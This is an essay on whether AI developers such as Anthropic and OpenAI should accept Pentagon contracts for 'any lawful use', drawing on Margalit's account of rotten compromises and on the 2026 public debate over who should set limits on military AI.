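The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks only a very few compromises are always wrong. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), he calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, which he defines as a regime of cruelty and humiliation. He argues that people must avoid such compromises whatever the consequences. He calls other bad compromises merely "shabby" and thinks people may sometimes accept them, especially for the sake of peace.

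An agreement can be rotten because of who the other party is. Margalit thinks this was the problem with the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. The transfer of territory was not shameful enough in itself to make the agreement rotten, and nobody doubted that the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, sincerely wanted peace. An agreement between admirable people can also be rotten because of its content. Margalit's example is the US Constitution, which accepted slavery and required free states to return people who had escaped from it.

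By this standard, the Pentagon's terms were at worst shabby. The United States in 2026 had elections and courts that could rule against the government, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did in Anthropic's case. A contract for any lawful use permits many things, but it does not set up a regime of cruelty. The answer would change if a supplier knew that a government was using AI surveillance to persecute a minority.

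Anthropic's two red lines don't fit Margalit's category well, either. The autonomous weapons line could lapse as models improve, so it isn't absolute. The surveillance line is closer, because Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". But it protects only people in the United States, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. Margalit's test is about treating human beings as human beings, so it would apply to people in every country.

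A red line can be justified without being absolute. A company may refuse to bargain over a use because it expects each concession to lead to another, or because its staff could not honestly do the work. These are good reasons, but a developer that has them should be able to say what evidence would change its mind. It should also be slow to call a competitor's decision to sign unforgivable.

Threats make it harder to judge whether joining is wrong. Margalit distinguishes compromise from coercion, which he defines as a threat that leaves every option much worse than the status quo. When asked how to deal with an inhuman regime that has nuclear weapons, he said he had no recipe. Anthropic faced a milder form of coercion in February, because it could no longer keep its existing contract.

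### Who should set the limits?

Margalit also points out that a compromise recognises the other side's position as legitimate. A developer that accepts "any lawful use" therefore recognises the government's claim to decide what the developer's models are for. The main public argument of 2026 was about whether that claim is right.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued the government's case in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He asked what standard should decide which uses to allow, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. The public did not elect Amodei and can't remove him. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, told the *New York Post* that suppliers who go beyond the law want a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*).

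Luckey's better argument is that even a clause against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the clause is in a supplier's contract, the supplier gets a say in those decisions.

People who admire Anthropic's limits can test their view by imagining a supplier with different politics. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, describes a hypothetical administration in 2029 that wants AI to process asylum claims or enforce civil rights law, but xAI refuses to support the work. Rozenshtein thinks that administration should be free to drop xAI, and that the same principle lets the Pentagon drop Anthropic.

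The best reply is that declining to sell is not governing, since a government that can buy elsewhere keeps all its powers. Wiblin (2026) argues that Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean two different things: that elected leaders should control the military, and that private citizens should do whatever those leaders ask. Forcing people to work on projects they oppose is more typical of dictatorships. Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants. The poll has no legal force, but it weakens the claim that Anthropic was defying the public.

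The two sides were closer on this point than their language suggested. Emil Michael called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" (Fortune, 2026). Yet Amodei accepted that choosing other contractors was the Pentagon's "prerogative", and Thayer, defending the Pentagon, accepted that a company may decline to do business with it. According to *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the dispute looked on the surface like normal bargaining between a buyer and a seller until the administration went beyond cancelling the contract.

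They still disagreed about suppliers already embedded in military systems. Thayer argues that a company can't expect the benefits of that position while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. The worry is fair when a supplier can withhold its service in the middle of an operation. Anthropic couldn't do that, but OpenAI's filters can block a request as it arrives. Thayer's argument therefore applies better to OpenAI's contract, which the Pentagon accepted, than to Anthropic's, which it rejected.

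The case for suppliers' limits rests on gaps in the law, such as the surveillance gap Amodei described. Congress never considered and approved the use of AI to monitor millions of people at once. A developer that follows the law in such a case isn't deferring to voters, because their representatives haven't decided the question.

Critics of Anthropic can answer that a gap in the law doesn't give a company the authority to fill it. Rozenshtein points out that intelligence agencies may need AI to find real threats in public information, and that autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce casualties. Reasonable people disagree about both, and settling such disagreements is Congress's job. Leamer (2026), who runs an advocacy group for American AI leadership, wrote that "corporate compliance offices" should not dictate the outcome. Companies can also abandon limits they set themselves. A critic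 writing in Fortune in May partly admired Anthropic's stand but asked why anyone should trust a company that could change its mind tomorrow.

These reasons strongly support action by Congress, but they give a company little reason to sell in the meantime. A developer can refuse a use and ask Congress to decide for everyone. Fourteen Catholic theologians and ethicists defended Anthropic's refusal on moral grounds in a court brief, calling the company "a responsible and moral corporate citizen", according to OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*. Companies that sign may also be acting responsibly, but they can rely on the government's authority only for uses that legislators have considered. For other uses, a developer that knows the danger is still partly responsible.

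Thompson's second argument was about power. Gruber (2026) quotes him saying that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have had every incentive to destroy it. Wiblin replies that this may predict how governments behave but does not justify their behavior. He adds that a government with that fear would have looked at the whole industry, whereas the Pentagon punished one company over a contract.

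### Telling sincere reasons from convenient ones

A developer that wants to improve the rules and one that only wants the contract would both say "We can do more good inside." The developer may not know its own motive, since people easily believe arguments that benefit them. Sincerity also doesn't settle whether joining is right. Chamberlain was sincere, and Lepora and Goodin explicitly reject pure intentions as a defence. Motives still matter because they help predict whether the developer will use its influence once it has joined.

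Statements are weak evidence of motive, so it makes more sense to look for conduct that an opportunist would find expensive.

| Conduct | What it would cost an opportunist | OpenAI's record with the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| **Asking for rivals to get the same terms** | Its advantage over them | Asked when it signed |
| **Publishing the terms** | Critics could find the weak clauses | Published excerpts |
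| **Supporting a law with similar limits** | The freedom to drop the limits later | Backed laws on the highest-risk military uses |
| **Leaving if the customer breaks the terms** | The contract | No publicly known breach |

OpenAI's request for equal terms is only weak evidence in its favour, because the Pentagon already wanted a common baseline. Its opposition to Anthropic's designation is somewhat better evidence, since the designation hurt a competitor. But OpenAI also had a selfish reason to oppose it, because a government that could punish one developer over contract terms could do the same to OpenAI. The timing of the deal fits either motive, since OpenAI may have been waiting until its safeguards were ready, as it said, or until a rival lost the business.

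A developer that says it joined a framework to change its terms could support that claim by publishing what it asked for and did not get, since an opportunist would have few failed requests to show. Officials may object to some disclosures, particularly about classified work, but the developer could still give the list to an independent reviewer.

Refusing can also be self-serving, so it needs the same test. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, which gave up leverage that a company mainly interested in winning the dispute would have wanted to keep. He also wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This shows that the company will lose money over a policy, although this one also holds back its Chinese competitors. A refusal would look less sincere if the company later accepted similar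 terms from a customer that attracted less attention.

A developer's conduct is most informative late, when staying in the framework no longer does any good but is still profitable. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say which breach of the terms would make the company leave. If a developer says before signing which breach would make it leave, its own employees can hold it to that promise.
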